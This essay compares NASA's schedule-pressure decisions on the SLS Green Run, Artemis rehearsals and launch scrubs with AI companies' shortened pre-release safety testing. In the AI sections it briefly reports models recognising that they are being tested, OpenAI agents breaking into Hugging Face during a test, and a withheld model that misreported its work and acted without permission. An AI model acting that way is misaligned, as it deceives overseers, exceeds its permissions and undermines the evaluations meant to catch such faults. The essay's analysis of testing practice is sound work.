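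It is also unclear how hard the White House was pushing. Davis's sources suspected that it wanted a triumph during President Trump's first term, or that early crewed flights would protect the rocket from commercial rivals. Matthew Hersch, a historian at Harvard, told him this was "the kind of political pressure that gets people killed". But a launch in the first half of 2020 would still have fallen within that term and before the November election, and the White House chose not to spend the money for it, which was less than $1 billion. A president determined to meet a political deadline would probably have spent it, so this is a weak test of how NASA behaves under strong pressure.

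The study's one firm deadline favoured the more cautious option of flying without a crew. Gerstenmaier had ruled out a launch much later than 2019, and a crewed flight was likely to miss that deadline by a few months.

The request also improved the more cautious plan to launch first without a crew. The study team found that the upper stage could withstand debris better than engineers had thought, and Orion's managers decided to test the abort system earlier so they could fix any faults sooner.

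### If the change had been cheap

Cliff Sims, a former White House aide, claims that Trump came close to offering NASA unlimited money for a much harder goal than flying a crew on the first launch. On 24 April 2017, Sims says, the president asked Lightfoot whether NASA could reach Mars by the end of his term with all the money it could ever need. Lightfoot said it was impossible, according to *New White House Aide Memoir Reveals Trump Wanted to Send NASA to Mars* (Reisinger, 2019). The story comes from a single memoir. Less than three weeks later, Lightfoot told reporters that the administration had not asked NASA to go to Mars by 2024.

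More money would have removed one of the main obstacles to the crewed first flight, whereas no amount could have produced a Mars landing on that schedule. Lightfoot believed that an extra heat shield test on a smaller model, along with normal safety processes, would have made the remaining risk acceptable. The safety panel could advise against the flight but not forbid it. With the money and a president who wanted the flight, NASA might well have agreed to it. Risk would have been the only reason left to refuse, and the public record doesn't show that NASA would have refused on that basis.

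Cost and safety were more closely linked than the headlines implied. Much of the $600 million to $900 million was for equipment that keeps people alive, so the cost partly reflected how unready the capsule was. If NASA had built the missing systems into the capsule from the start, the change could have been cheap, and it would have been less risky because engineers would have had years to test them.

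Saving money did not always make the programme safer, though. NASA had postponed the full life support system, so the uncrewed flight could not test it. NASA tested life support technology on the International Space Station, but the complete system first flew in 2026, with four people depending on it. One of NASA's stated aims for that mission was to prove that the system worked.

### Why money pulls the other way in AI

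The 2017 proposal to fly a crew on the first launch was riskier than the existing plan. It was also more expensive, because a crew would have needed displays, software and life support. If NASA did nothing, the more cautious plan stayed in place. At an AI company, by contrast, the model already exists by the time staff argue about whether it needs more testing. Releasing it brings in income, while more testing costs money and delays that income.

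Suppose a new model would earn a company an extra $10 million a day, and its safety staff want another 30 days to test it. The delay would postpone $300 million of income, not counting the cost of testing. To match NASA's position, the company would have to spend $300 million more to release the model early than to wait. Financial considerations would usually favor early release at an AI company, whereas they favored caution at NASA.

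AI companies do not always take the cheaper course. OpenAI paused training on its latest models in August 2026, though it was presumably still paying for its computers. An accident could also cost a company far more than a month's sales. But an accident may never happen, so its cost is much harder to budget for than the cost of a delay, which a manager can estimate from a sales forecast.

A tight budget can lead an AI company to the safer choice when the riskier product still has to be built. If a company wanted its model to run a chemistry laboratory without supervision, it would have to buy robots, write control software and find a site. Lack of money might stop that project before any safety review did, much as it helped to stop the crewed flight. Most release decisions are different, because the finished model already has the dangerous ability and the company has to spend money to restrict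 it.

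## Cutting tests short to meet a date

The big tests come near the end of a project, when earlier delays have often used up the spare time. Managers who want to keep a date can drop a test, accept a partial result, or skip retesting after a repair. NASA considered dropping a test of the Space Launch System in 2019 and later did the other two.

### The engine test that NASA kept

The core stage was the newest part of the rocket. Its engines had flown on the Space Shuttle, but nobody had run four of them together on this stage, with its new pipes, computers and software. NASA planned eight tests of the stage, called the Green Run, at the Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. In the last one, engineers would hold the stage down and fire all four engines for about eight minutes, as long as in a real launch.

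In March 2019, Boeing told NASA that the first launch would slip again, into 2021. On 26 March, Vice President Mike Pence announced a goal of landing people on the Moon by 2024, four years earlier than planned. The next day, NASA Administrator Jim Bridenstine suggested to a House subcommittee that the firing might not be necessary and that engineers could instead test each engine separately under harsh conditions. SpaceNews reported him as saying that skipping the firing could bring the launch forward by six months.

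NASA also considered firing the engines for a few seconds on the launch pad. Sloss (2019), in *NASA weighing SLS Green Run versus EM-1 schedule risks*, explained why this was a poor substitute. The pad's water system, which dampens noise and protects equipment, holds only enough water for a rocket that leaves within seconds. The engines also don't reach full power until after liftoff. NASA had fired new shuttles on the pad for 20 seconds, but only after much longer firings of a test version at Stennis.

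The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel urged NASA to keep the full test. Its chair, Patricia Sanders, said a short firing on the pad would not show how much margin the stage had. SpacePolicyOnline's *Safety Panel Doubles Down on Need for SLS Green Run Test* reported that the panel warned against "launch fever" at a later meeting, though it accepted that a firm date can help people concentrate. Bill Gerstenmaier, still head of human spaceflight, said NASA's analysis showed it could "potentially" skip the test. He favoured doing it anyway, because such tests turn up "unknown unknowns", problems nobody thought to check for.

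On 25 July, two weeks after Gerstenmaier lost his post in a reshuffle, Bridenstine announced that NASA would keep the test he had hoped to drop. Safety may not have been the only reason. Stennis, which is in Mississippi, had already modified its test stand for the firing, and Mississippi senator Roger Wicker chaired the committee that oversees NASA. Even so, NASA accepted a later launch to keep the test.

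### The shutdown after 67 seconds

NASA fired the engines on 16 January 2021, planning to run them for 485 seconds. John Shannon, who managed the rocket at Boeing, had said that engineers would have all the data they needed after about 250 seconds. The engines shut down after 67.2 seconds, according to The Space Review's *Green Run, yellow light* (2021).

NASA's *Green Run Update* (2021) traced the shutdown to the hydraulics that swivel the engines to steer the rocket. During a deliberately demanding manoeuvre, a reading went outside its limits, and the computers ended the test. Engineers had set those limits cautiously because they were testing the stage that would later fly. In flight, the rocket would have kept flying with its remaining hydraulic power units.

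Bridenstine thought NASA might not need to repeat the test. He wanted to keep the chance of a launch that year and pointed out that the first flight would carry no crew. "We can accept some risk here that we wouldn't normally accept," he said, according to Spaceflight Now's *Hydraulic system issue triggered early engine shutdown during SLS test-firing*. He added that a failure would set NASA back significantly. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle manager who sat on NASA's advisory council, recommended repeating the test and wrote that "schedule is secondary".

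NASA had wanted data for 23 objectives. A first check found that the team had met some but only partly met several that depended on running all four engines together. By the end of January, NASA and Boeing had decided to fire the engines again, this time for at least four minutes and preferably eight. The stage could take the extra wear because, by NASA's count, crews could fill and pressurise its tanks 20 more times, with seven of those set aside for Stennis.

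Engineers also changed the hydraulic limits before the second firing. The change looks justified, because they had seen in the first firing how the hydraulics behaved when the engines swivelled at their maximum required rate, and the old limits applied only on the test stand. The public accounts do not identify who approved it. On 18 March, 61 days after the shutdown, the engines ran for 499.6 seconds.

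The repeat test is good evidence that NASA held to its test requirements, though the schedule pressure had eased. Bridenstine left office four days after the shutdown, with the change of president. Congress had also provided only a quarter of the money NASA requested for a lunar lander, so a landing in 2024 was almost certainly unachievable.

The Green Run also revealed a problem of the kind Gerstenmaier had in mind, which testing each engine on its own would have missed. Liquid hydrogen has to flow through the engines to chill them before they start. The designers expected gravity to draw it through, but at Stennis it did not flow properly through a couple of the engines because of the way the pipes ran inside the stage. Operators had to raise the tank pressure slightly to start the flow (Sloss, 2022, *Artemis 1 launch team overcomes obstacles to complete WDR test objectives*).

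### The rehearsal that stopped at 29 seconds

In April 2022, NASA tried three times to complete a wet dress rehearsal with the whole rocket in Florida. On 3 April, fans that keep hazardous fumes out of the launch platform failed. The team called off a second attempt the next day. NASASpaceflight (2022) reported that a faulty helium valve had ruled out fuelling the upper stage by the third attempt, on 14 April, and that a hydrogen leak appeared when the core stage was only partly full. NASA said in *Artemis I Moon Rocket Arrives at Vehicle Assembly Building* (2022) that it had met most of its objectives, but took the rocket in for repairs and planned another rehearsal.

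The fourth attempt, on 20 June, started late because the launch team chose, as a precaution, to wait almost two hours while technicians replaced a failed controller for the nitrogen supply. The team could have used a backup, and no launch rule required a second working controller.

Later that day, the team filled both stages completely for the first time at the pad. Then hydrogen leaked from a connection in the line that chills the engines. An operator lowered the pressure when the hydrogen concentration reached 3.9%, just under the 4% limit. After several attempts to stop the leak, the team closed the line and continued the countdown.

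With the line closed, the engines could not get cold enough to start. Engineers therefore "masked" some of the launch commit criteria, so the ground computers registered the failed checks but continued the countdown. This was reasonable because nobody intended to light the engines that day, and Boeing's engineers had first checked that pressurising the tank with the line closed would not damage it.

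No one could mask the checks on the rocket's own computers, which take over in the last half minute. The team knew those checks would stop the countdown almost immediately. It stopped with 29 seconds left, short of the planned 9.3 seconds.

That left several things undone. The team had not chilled the engines with hydrogen at the pad. It had planned to count down twice, resetting the clock to ten minutes in between, but ran out of time for the second. It also did not reach the commands in the last seconds, including the one that starts the boosters' steering units with 28 seconds left.

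Officials said the next day that they had met about 90% of their goals, according to *NASA Moon rocket test met 90% of objectives* (2022). The team had missed 13 of the 128 functions planned for the final countdown, FOX Weather reported. On 24 June, NASA declared the rehearsals complete.

NASA argued that earlier tests had covered the commands it still needed to check. Launch staff had practised resetting the clock in simulations, and the engines had started twice at Stennis. NASA ran the booster steering units separately that weekend, while the rocket was still on the pad. It also planned to do some checks earlier in the launch countdown.

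Jim Free, NASA's head of exploration systems, had said a week earlier that if the rehearsal ran into trouble, his instinct would be to delay committing to a launch until engineers had "run to ground" every problem. Free was not at the 24 June briefing, but his deputy said Free agreed that the test was complete, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Not Ready to Commit to Artemis I Launch Date* (2022).

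A fifth rehearsal would probably have made NASA miss its August launch dates, though officials did not say that they decided against one because of the schedule. The rocket arrived in the assembly building on 2 July, and officials expected repairs and final work there to take six to eight weeks. The next launch period opened on 23 August, and the one after that on 20 September.

This was less serious than a plain lowering of testing standards. NASA published its test objectives, admitted which ones it had missed and could cite other tests for most of those. But it had not tested chilling the engines with the pad's own equipment, which the leak had shown to be unreliable.

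### Did the untested part cause the later trouble?

The first launch attempt, on 29 August, was also the team's first chance to chill the engines with hydrogen at the pad. It failed because a sensor on engine three showed a temperature that was too high. In Sloss's *EGS Integration Console engineers review Artemis I campaign*, the engineers recalled that the same sensor had given odd readings at Stennis. They had written a special launch rule to deal with it, which one of them jokingly called probably the most complicated in human history.

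The engineers later concluded that the hydrogen had been flowing and the engine had probably been ready. If NASA had repaired the leak in June and finished the rehearsal, it would probably have seen the odd reading then, with time to study it and simplify the rule.

The second attempt, in early September, failed because hydrogen leaked during fuelling, before the team reached the chilling step. The team had filled the tank in June, so finishing the countdown then would not have exposed the leak. But NASA had planned repairs to the same set of connections after June, and the August attempt was the first fuelling since then. A fuelling test after the repairs might have caught the problem. NASA ran one on 21 September, after both attempts had failed.

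Skipping part of the rehearsal did not put anyone in danger in this case, because the countdown repeated the missing steps and the team stopped when a reading looked wrong. It did lead to a failed launch attempt. Checks during a countdown can only catch problems that show up before liftoff.

### Rehearsing with a crew waiting

NASA did not test-fire the core stage for Artemis II, having treated the Green Run as proof of the design that later stages share. Davenport noted in *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal, critical milestone to launch* that the new stage therefore held supercold propellant for the first time at the Florida rehearsal.

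During that rehearsal, on 2 February 2026, hydrogen leaked from the connection that had caused problems in 2022. The team spent hours dealing with the leak before filling the tanks, but ground computers stopped the first of two planned countdowns with 5 minutes 15 seconds left. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said the leak had "caught us off guard" despite extensive tests of the fuel lines, according to Scientific American's *NASA delays Artemis II moon mission after critical test raises issues* (2026).

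NASA (2026) again reported that it had met many of its objectives, but this time it gave up the three remaining launch dates in February and scheduled a second rehearsal.

Technicians replaced the seals and partly filled the hydrogen tank on 12 February to check them. The flow was too weak, probably because of a clogged filter, so they planned to replace the filter too. On 19 February the team filled both stages without a hydrogen leak and ran both countdowns, stopping the second with 29 seconds left. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Could Launch As Soon as March Following Successful WDR* described the 29-second mark as the planned stopping point.

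In 2022, the test fell short of its goal when the countdown stopped with 29 seconds left. NASA had a reason to ask for less in 2026, because the rocket had since completed those last seconds in a real launch.

The helium fault then sent the rocket back to the assembly building. Engineers redesigned a connection on the upper stage's helium line. Astronomy's *Artemis 2 on track for April 1 launch* (2026) reported that they also replaced batteries and fitted new seals on the pipe that feeds liquid oxygen to the core stage. On 12 March, NASA said it would not fuel the rocket again before launch day.

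Lori Glaze, who ran the Artemis programme, wanted to be able to launch if the team managed to fill the tanks again, because every fuelling shortens their life, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II’s Launch Around The Moon* (2026). The wear is real, but by itself it is a weak reason to skip another fuelling test. NASA had allowed 22 fuellings for the first core stage. If the second had a similar allowance, two full fuellings and a partial one had used little of it.

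The order of events on launch day is a better argument. Astronauts board only after the tanks are full, so a serious leak during fuelling would have stopped the launch before anyone boarded. A leak in the last minutes before launch, like the one on 2 February, would have happened with four people on board, although the computers would still have stopped the countdown.

Nobody dissented at the readiness review. On 1 April the fuelling went smoothly, without significant hydrogen leaks, and the rocket launched that evening. NASA had met its requirement for a successful rehearsal but had then changed parts of the rocket, so the rehearsal could not show whether the new oxygen seals would hold.

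| Test | Plan | Result | What NASA did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine firing, 16 January 2021 | 485 seconds | 67.2 seconds | Repeated it |
| Engine firing, 18 March 2021 | About 8 minutes | 499.6 seconds | Ended the Green Run |
| Rehearsal, 14 April 2022 | Fuelling of the core stage only | Core stage partly full | Made repairs and repeated it |
| Rehearsal, 20 June 2022 | Two countdowns, to 9.3 seconds | One countdown, to 29 seconds | Declared the rehearsals complete |
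| Rehearsal, 2 February 2026 | Two countdowns, to about 30 seconds | One countdown, to 5 minutes 15 seconds | Made repairs and repeated it |
| Rehearsal, 19 February 2026 | Two countdowns, to about 30 seconds | Both completed | Made repairs and launched without another fuelling test |

### How long AI companies test their models

AI safety frameworks list the abilities a company should test for, but they generally don't set a minimum testing time. A company can therefore cut testing from months to days without breaking a written criterion. NASA had planned to run its SLS countdown rehearsal to 9.3 seconds before liftoff, so its managers had to explain why stopping at 29 seconds was close enough.

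The first prominent dispute over testing time concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. Employees said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had completed the required tests and had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

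In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the newspaper that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. They said some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. One tester called the change "reckless", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

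Other outlets repeated these figures, but they all relied on the same report and its mostly anonymous sources. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave the report some support under its own name, writing that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

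Automation is a reasonable way to test quickly for dangers that testers already know about. Once they have found that a model can help with a particular kind of attack, they can write a test for it and run it on the next model in hours. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after about eight weeks of work, so a one-week test would have missed them.

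Testers also complained that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of some models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical. NASA reasoned similarly in June 2022, when it used earlier tests to cover functions the rehearsal had missed. But NASA could list all 13 functions and look for an earlier test of each, while an AI company has no complete list of what its model can do. A little more training can also change many of the model's answers at once.

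### Too little access and computing power

As of July 2026, some outside testers said they still got days of access to a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared one connection with capped usage. Larger tests had also become very expensive because of the computing power they needed.

A usage cap matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 attempts at a task. A tester who can run the task 300 times has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 95% for 3,000 runs. A tester with a small quota is therefore quite likely to miss the problem and honestly report that nothing went wrong.

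Some tests cost more because the old ones have become too easy for current models. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models can also now recognise tests, so testers need extra time to work out how a model would behave if it didn't know it was being tested.

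Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its system card reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received an early version less than two weeks before the release. The model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. Anthropic also disclosed in the system card that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to fix problems in the tests used to evaluate it.

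OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, however, is evidence that a short schedule can leave enough time to act on a doubtful result. The company released the model 27 days after first warning about its hacking ability. That is much shorter than GPT-4's six months, but in that time staff replaced the test that the model might have seen in training.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testing periods are short because companies give access voluntarily. Testers have to "stay on their good side", he told Axios. A tester who insists on another month may not get access to the next model. NASA's safety panel had no power to stop a launch either, but Congress created it, and it could criticise the agency in public without losing its role.

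Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training. He argues that a dangerous model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Earlier testing would also reduce some of the pressure in the last weeks before a release. Testers would still need time with the final version, for the same reason a repaired rocket needs a new check.

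Finding a problem late is also riskier for AI than it was for the rocket. When the launch team found an odd reading in August 2022, the rocket was still on the ground, and the countdown rules required the team to stop. Once a company has released a model, users may be the first to find problems that a shortened test missed. The company can withdraw or restrict the model, but by then someone may have misused it.

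### What happened to drugs approved just before a deadline

NASA has flown this rocket only twice, and much of the evidence on rushed AI tests comes from anonymous staff. Drug regulation offers many more cases. In 1992, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for finishing its drug reviews.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the effects of review deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008). They looked at the timing of decisions on new drugs submitted since 1950 and found that once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all others approved under the deadline system.

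| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for other drugs. If 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, about 10% of the deadline drugs would be. The confidence interval is wide because safety withdrawals are rare. With the same 2% starting point, it runs from less than 3% to about 36%, so the study is much better evidence that a difference exists than of its size.

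FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and replied that the association remained. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis that again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems. They suggested that the deadlines had shortened the discussions late in a review.

A harder objection is that drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. Reviewers can approve an easy case early, while a worrying one takes until the last weeks, so these drugs might have caused more trouble later even without a deadline. The comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably difficult too, but it also included the easy ones. Nobody assigned deadlines to drugs at random, so the study cannot rule this explanation out.

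FDA reviewers could meet their deadlines by approving a drug, turning it down, or asking for more data. If the link is causal, a deadline can affect the quality of a decision even when reviewers can refuse and earn nothing from approval. An AI company that tests its own model has a stronger reason than FDA reviewers to approve the release.

The study supports looking closely at approvals made just before a deadline, but it cannot show that any particular approval was unsafe. NASA's June 2022 decision would deserve such a look, as would the release of a model days after its testers got access. To run the same comparison for AI, researchers would need each model's planned release date, the length of time testers had the final version, and an agreed way to count safety problems after release. Carpenter and his colleagues could get their counts from public records of withdrawals and warnings.

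## Calling off a launch or delaying a release

NASA scrubbed the first two attempts to launch Artemis I, on 29 August and 3 September 2022, rather than relax its launch limits. Over the next ten weeks, it faced harder decisions about a self-destruct system, two hurricanes, damaged sealant and a leaking valve.

### The temperature reading on 29 August

NASA had good reasons to want a launch that day. Vice President Kamala Harris had come to watch, along with members of Congress and officials from partner countries, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *No-Go for Artemis I Today*. The countdown was already late. Nearby storms had held up the team for about an hour, because launch rules allow no more than a 20% chance of lightning within five miles of the pad. The team then spent more time on a small hydrogen leak and on an apparent crack in the core stage, which turned out to be only in the foam.

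AmericaSpace's *Artemis I Scrubs, Teams Realign for Next Attempt NET Friday* (2022) reports that hydrogen had chilled three of the engines to about -410°F (-246°C), but the sensor on engine 3 read only about -380°F (-229°C). That reading broke the launch rule for chilling the engines. The team raised the pressure to push more hydrogen through, and a vent valve began to leak. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson stopped the countdown at 40 minutes and scrubbed the launch at 8:34 a.m., one minute into the two-hour launch window (AmericaSpace, 2022).

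Engineers had distrusted that sensor since the Stennis tests. During the countdown they shut off the flow to the other three engines and sent all the hydrogen through engine three. Other instruments showed that the hydrogen was flowing, but the sensor's reading stayed high. Phil Weber, the lead launch project engineer, later told Sloss that "we were probably OK, but we didn't know that".

Replacing the sensor would probably have meant taking the rocket back to its assembly building. Before the next attempt, engineers instead replaced the complicated rule with a simpler one, which required them to start the flow, confirm it with other instruments and keep it going for long enough. This revision looks justified because the test on engine three could have failed, since a blocked line would have shown little or no flow. Engineers at both NASA centres and their contractors agreed on the change,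 though Sloss does not mention approval by anyone independent of the schedule.

### The leak on 3 September

Hydrogen began leaking from a fuel line fitting soon after fuelling started. SpaceNews reported that the concentration reached two or three times the 4% limit in place at the time. The team twice let the fitting warm up and then cooled it again, and once tried to force it back into place with helium pressure. None of this worked, and mission managers scrubbed the launch three hours before the window opened.

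NASA Administrator Bill Nelson said he felt "no pressure whatsoever" to launch. The scrub over the leak fits that claim, but it was an easy decision because the leak was far over the limit and the team had run out of fixes. The 29 August scrub is better evidence that NASA took its rules seriously, because the engineers had a plausible argument that the engine was ready.

Preparations for the 3 September launch attempt showed a sign of haste. Before the leak, an operator had accidentally raised the pressure in the hydrogen line. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Targets Late September For Next Artemis I Launch Attempt* reports that managers apologised to the operator because they had switched a normally automatic step to manual control at the last minute and left too little time to practise it. NASA had not established whether the error caused the leak. Engineers then took about three weeks to rewrite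 the procedures and software and retrain the team.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Since engine three was probably cold enough, the first scrub may look like a mistake. Whether it was depends on the costs of a failure and of a delay. Let p be the extra chance of losing the rocket because of the problem, L the loss, and C the cost of waiting. Stopping makes sense when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

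CBS News' *NASA's Artemis moon rocket cleared for third launch try early Wednesday* gives the rocket's price as $4.1 billion. If a scrub costs $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the team should scrub the launch when a problem adds more than a 10 / 4,100 chance of losing the rocket, which is about 0.24%, or 1 in 410.

If starting a warm engine would certainly destroy the rocket, the engineers would have to be more than 99.76% sure that the engine was cold. If a warm start would destroy the rocket only one time in ten, 97.6% would be enough. Weber said "probably", which is less certain than either figure.

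A rule like this has to produce many false alarms. If a team received 1,000 warnings, each with a 1% chance of being a real and fatal fault, launching every time would lose about ten rockets, worth $41 billion. Scrubbing every time would be the better choice because it would cost $10 billion, even though about 990 of the scrubs would turn out to be unnecessary.

The calculation counts only the risk that waiting can remove. Any new rocket might fail for reasons nobody has found, and a team that counted those too would never launch. The threshold also depends on the date, and would rise to 2.4% if missing the last day of a launch period cost $100 million. Schedule can therefore legitimately affect the decision, but a manager who wants to launch may underestimate p. A limit written in advance helps because the team can compare a reading with it instead of arguing about probabilities while the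 launch window is open.

### Extending the self-destruct certification

If the rocket veered off course, a Space Force officer could use its flight termination system to destroy it and protect people on the ground. The Space Force, which runs the launch range, had certified a battery in the system for 20 days. Workers could test or replace the battery only in the assembly building.

The original 20-day certification covered NASA's first two launch dates, 29 August and 2 September, but not the third, 5 September. SpaceNews reported that the Space Force extended it to 25 days in August, which covered all three. After the second scrub, NASA (2022) said that it would have to take the rocket indoors to reset the batteries. Days later, NASA asked for a longer extension so that it could replace the leaking seal at the pad, the only place where it could test the repair with supercold propellant.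 The Space Force agreed to cover 27 September and 2 October, the second of which was about seven weeks after the 20-day period began.

The Space Force, which is responsible for public safety and does not answer to NASA, approved both extensions. They fitted the dates NASA wanted, which would be a warning sign if NASA had approved them itself. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Weather Notwithstanding, NASA Sticks with Tuesday for Next Artemis Launch Attempt*, chief engineer John Blevins said that the Space Force had done the analysis and also took part in evaluating battery tests. When reporters asked what had convinced the Space Force, he said that giving details would be "silly". The extensions were probably justified, but outsiders have to take the evidence on trust. NASA never used the longer one because it had to move the rocket indoors for a hurricane.

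### Two hurricanes

On 23 September, a tropical depression was heading towards Florida, and forecasters gave an 80% chance that the weather on 27 September would not meet the launch rules. NASA still kept that launch date, and Tom Whitmeyer, a senior official, pointed out that the depression was "not even a named storm".

The rocket could withstand gusts of 74 knots (137 km/h) on the pad, but NASA could move it only in sustained winds below 40 knots. Preparing the rocket and moving it indoors took about three days, so managers had to decide before they knew how strong the storm would be. SpaceNews reported that leaving the rocket outside might preserve the 2 October launch date, while moving it indoors could make the late October launch period hard to reach as well. Eric Berger, a meteorologist and space journalist, argued that NASA should also give its workers time to protect their own homes.

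The next day, NASA called off the 27 September launch but waited for more data before deciding whether to move the rocket. Morris (2022) reported that managers ordered it indoors on 26 September, when the forecast had not improved. By then the storm had become Hurricane Ian. NASA delayed the launch before winds had exceeded any limit, but only after officials had publicly played down the threat.

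In early November, NASA took the rocket out again to prepare for a launch on 14 November. At the time, forecasters saw a 30% chance of a named storm, with winds of up to 40 knots. As the storm grew, NASA postponed the launch by two days but left the rocket on the pad. By the time the storm became Hurricane Nicole, the 8-to-12-hour trip back was too risky.

*NASA Upbeat About Artemis I After Hurricane Nicole’s Wrath* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2022) reports that the strongest gust at the height where the wind limit applied was 71 knots, below the limit of 74.4 knots. Because wind force rises with the square of the speed, the gust put about 91% as much force on the rocket as a wind at the limit would have. Engineers could check the wind speed against the limit because they had mounted a portable wind gauge at that height before the storm.

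NASA met the criterion partly through luck, since by then it could not have moved the rocket if the wind had risen another 4 knots. FOX Weather reported that Jim Free said NASA would have kept the rocket indoors if it had known a hurricane was coming. Schedule may not have been the only reason to stay out. AVweb's *NASA’s Artemis I To Remain Outdoors As Nicole Approaches* cites an unconfirmed Ars Technica report that NASA had limited the rocket's trips to avoid wearing it out, and had only one left.

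### Loose sealant and a leaking valve

Nicole tore away a 10-foot (3-metre) strip of sealant near the base of the cover over the crew capsule. Technicians could not reach the area at the pad. Free told CBS News that a loose piece might hit the rocket and, at worst, destroy it. Foam from a fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after engineers underestimated the danger.

This time engineers calculated where loose pieces might go and what damage they could do. CBS News reported that the analysis found the material too light to do significant damage even if it hit the rocket. NASA's *Managers Give “Go” to Proceed Toward Launch, Countdown Progressing* more cautiously described a "low likelihood" that more loose material would pose a critical risk. On 14 November the mission management team unanimously approved a launch without repairs. Mission manager Mike Sarafin asked for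 dissenting opinions and heard none. NASA had evidence for its decision, but the team that accepted the evidence was also deciding whether to keep the launch date.

The last problem came during the countdown on the night of 15 November, when a valve that tops up the core stage's hydrogen began to leak. Engineers had a written procedure for using another valve, but nobody had tried it with supercold fuel. The substitute could only open or close fully, so it might have caused a pressure spike and a larger leak. The engineers discussed this for so long that Blackwell-Thompson asked them to hurry. They recommended sending people to fix the leaking valve.

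According to Spaceflight Now (2022), two technicians and a safety engineer drove to the fuelled rocket, tightened the nuts around the valve, and spent nearly an hour at the pad in all. One of them, Trent Annis, described the creaking, venting rocket as "pretty scary". The team followed its rule against pumping hydrogen while people were at the pad. The repair worked, and the rocket took off 43 minutes late.

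NASA met its launch limits that night by fixing the fault, but it put three people at risk to avoid a scrub on a flight with no crew. It could have drained the tanks, repaired the valve and tried again on 19 November. The three had trained for such work, and NASA had sent a similar team to Apollo 11 in 1969, so the repair was not a reckless improvisation. Still, the stop-rule calculation above counts only the price of the rocket and leaves out the danger to these people.

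| Decision | Criterion fixed in advance | What NASA did | Evidence for any change | Independent approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub on 29 August | Engine chilling rule | Kept it and moved the date | No change | Not needed |
| New chilling rule | Same rule | Replaced it | Flow test on engine three | Unclear |
| Scrub on 3 September | 4% hydrogen | Kept it and moved the date | No change | Not needed |
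| Self-destruct battery | 20 days | Obtained two extensions | Unpublished analysis | Space Force |
| Hurricane Ian | Wind limits on the pad and in transit | Kept them and moved the date | No change | Not needed |
| Hurricane Nicole | 74.4 knots on the pad | Met it narrowly | No change | Not needed |
| Loose sealant | No specific limit made public | Accepted the damage | Debris analysis | Unclear |
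| Leaking valve | Hydrogen launch limits | Repaired the valve | No change | Not needed |

### AI releases that companies delayed or limited

In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, so that staff could do more safety tests. OpenAI had already delayed it in June for research reasons. Altman pointed out that the company could not take the weights back after publishing them. This makes L larger in the stop rule, because OpenAI could not limit the damage by withdrawing the model. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

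In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A limited release lets defenders start work before attackers get the same tool. It also needs less computing power than a public release, so it does not by itself prove that safety was the only motive.

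OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company scrapped the release in late September. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

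This is the closest AI case to the 29 August scrub, because OpenAI had a working product and a planned date, and gave up the date after poor test results. But NASA's engineers could point to a specific rule that the reading had broken, while Jain's "bar" could have been a score fixed months earlier or a judgement that staff reached after seeing the results. OpenAI also announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over how people could misuse its models. The timing gave OpenAI another reason to publicise the test results, though it does not make them less real.

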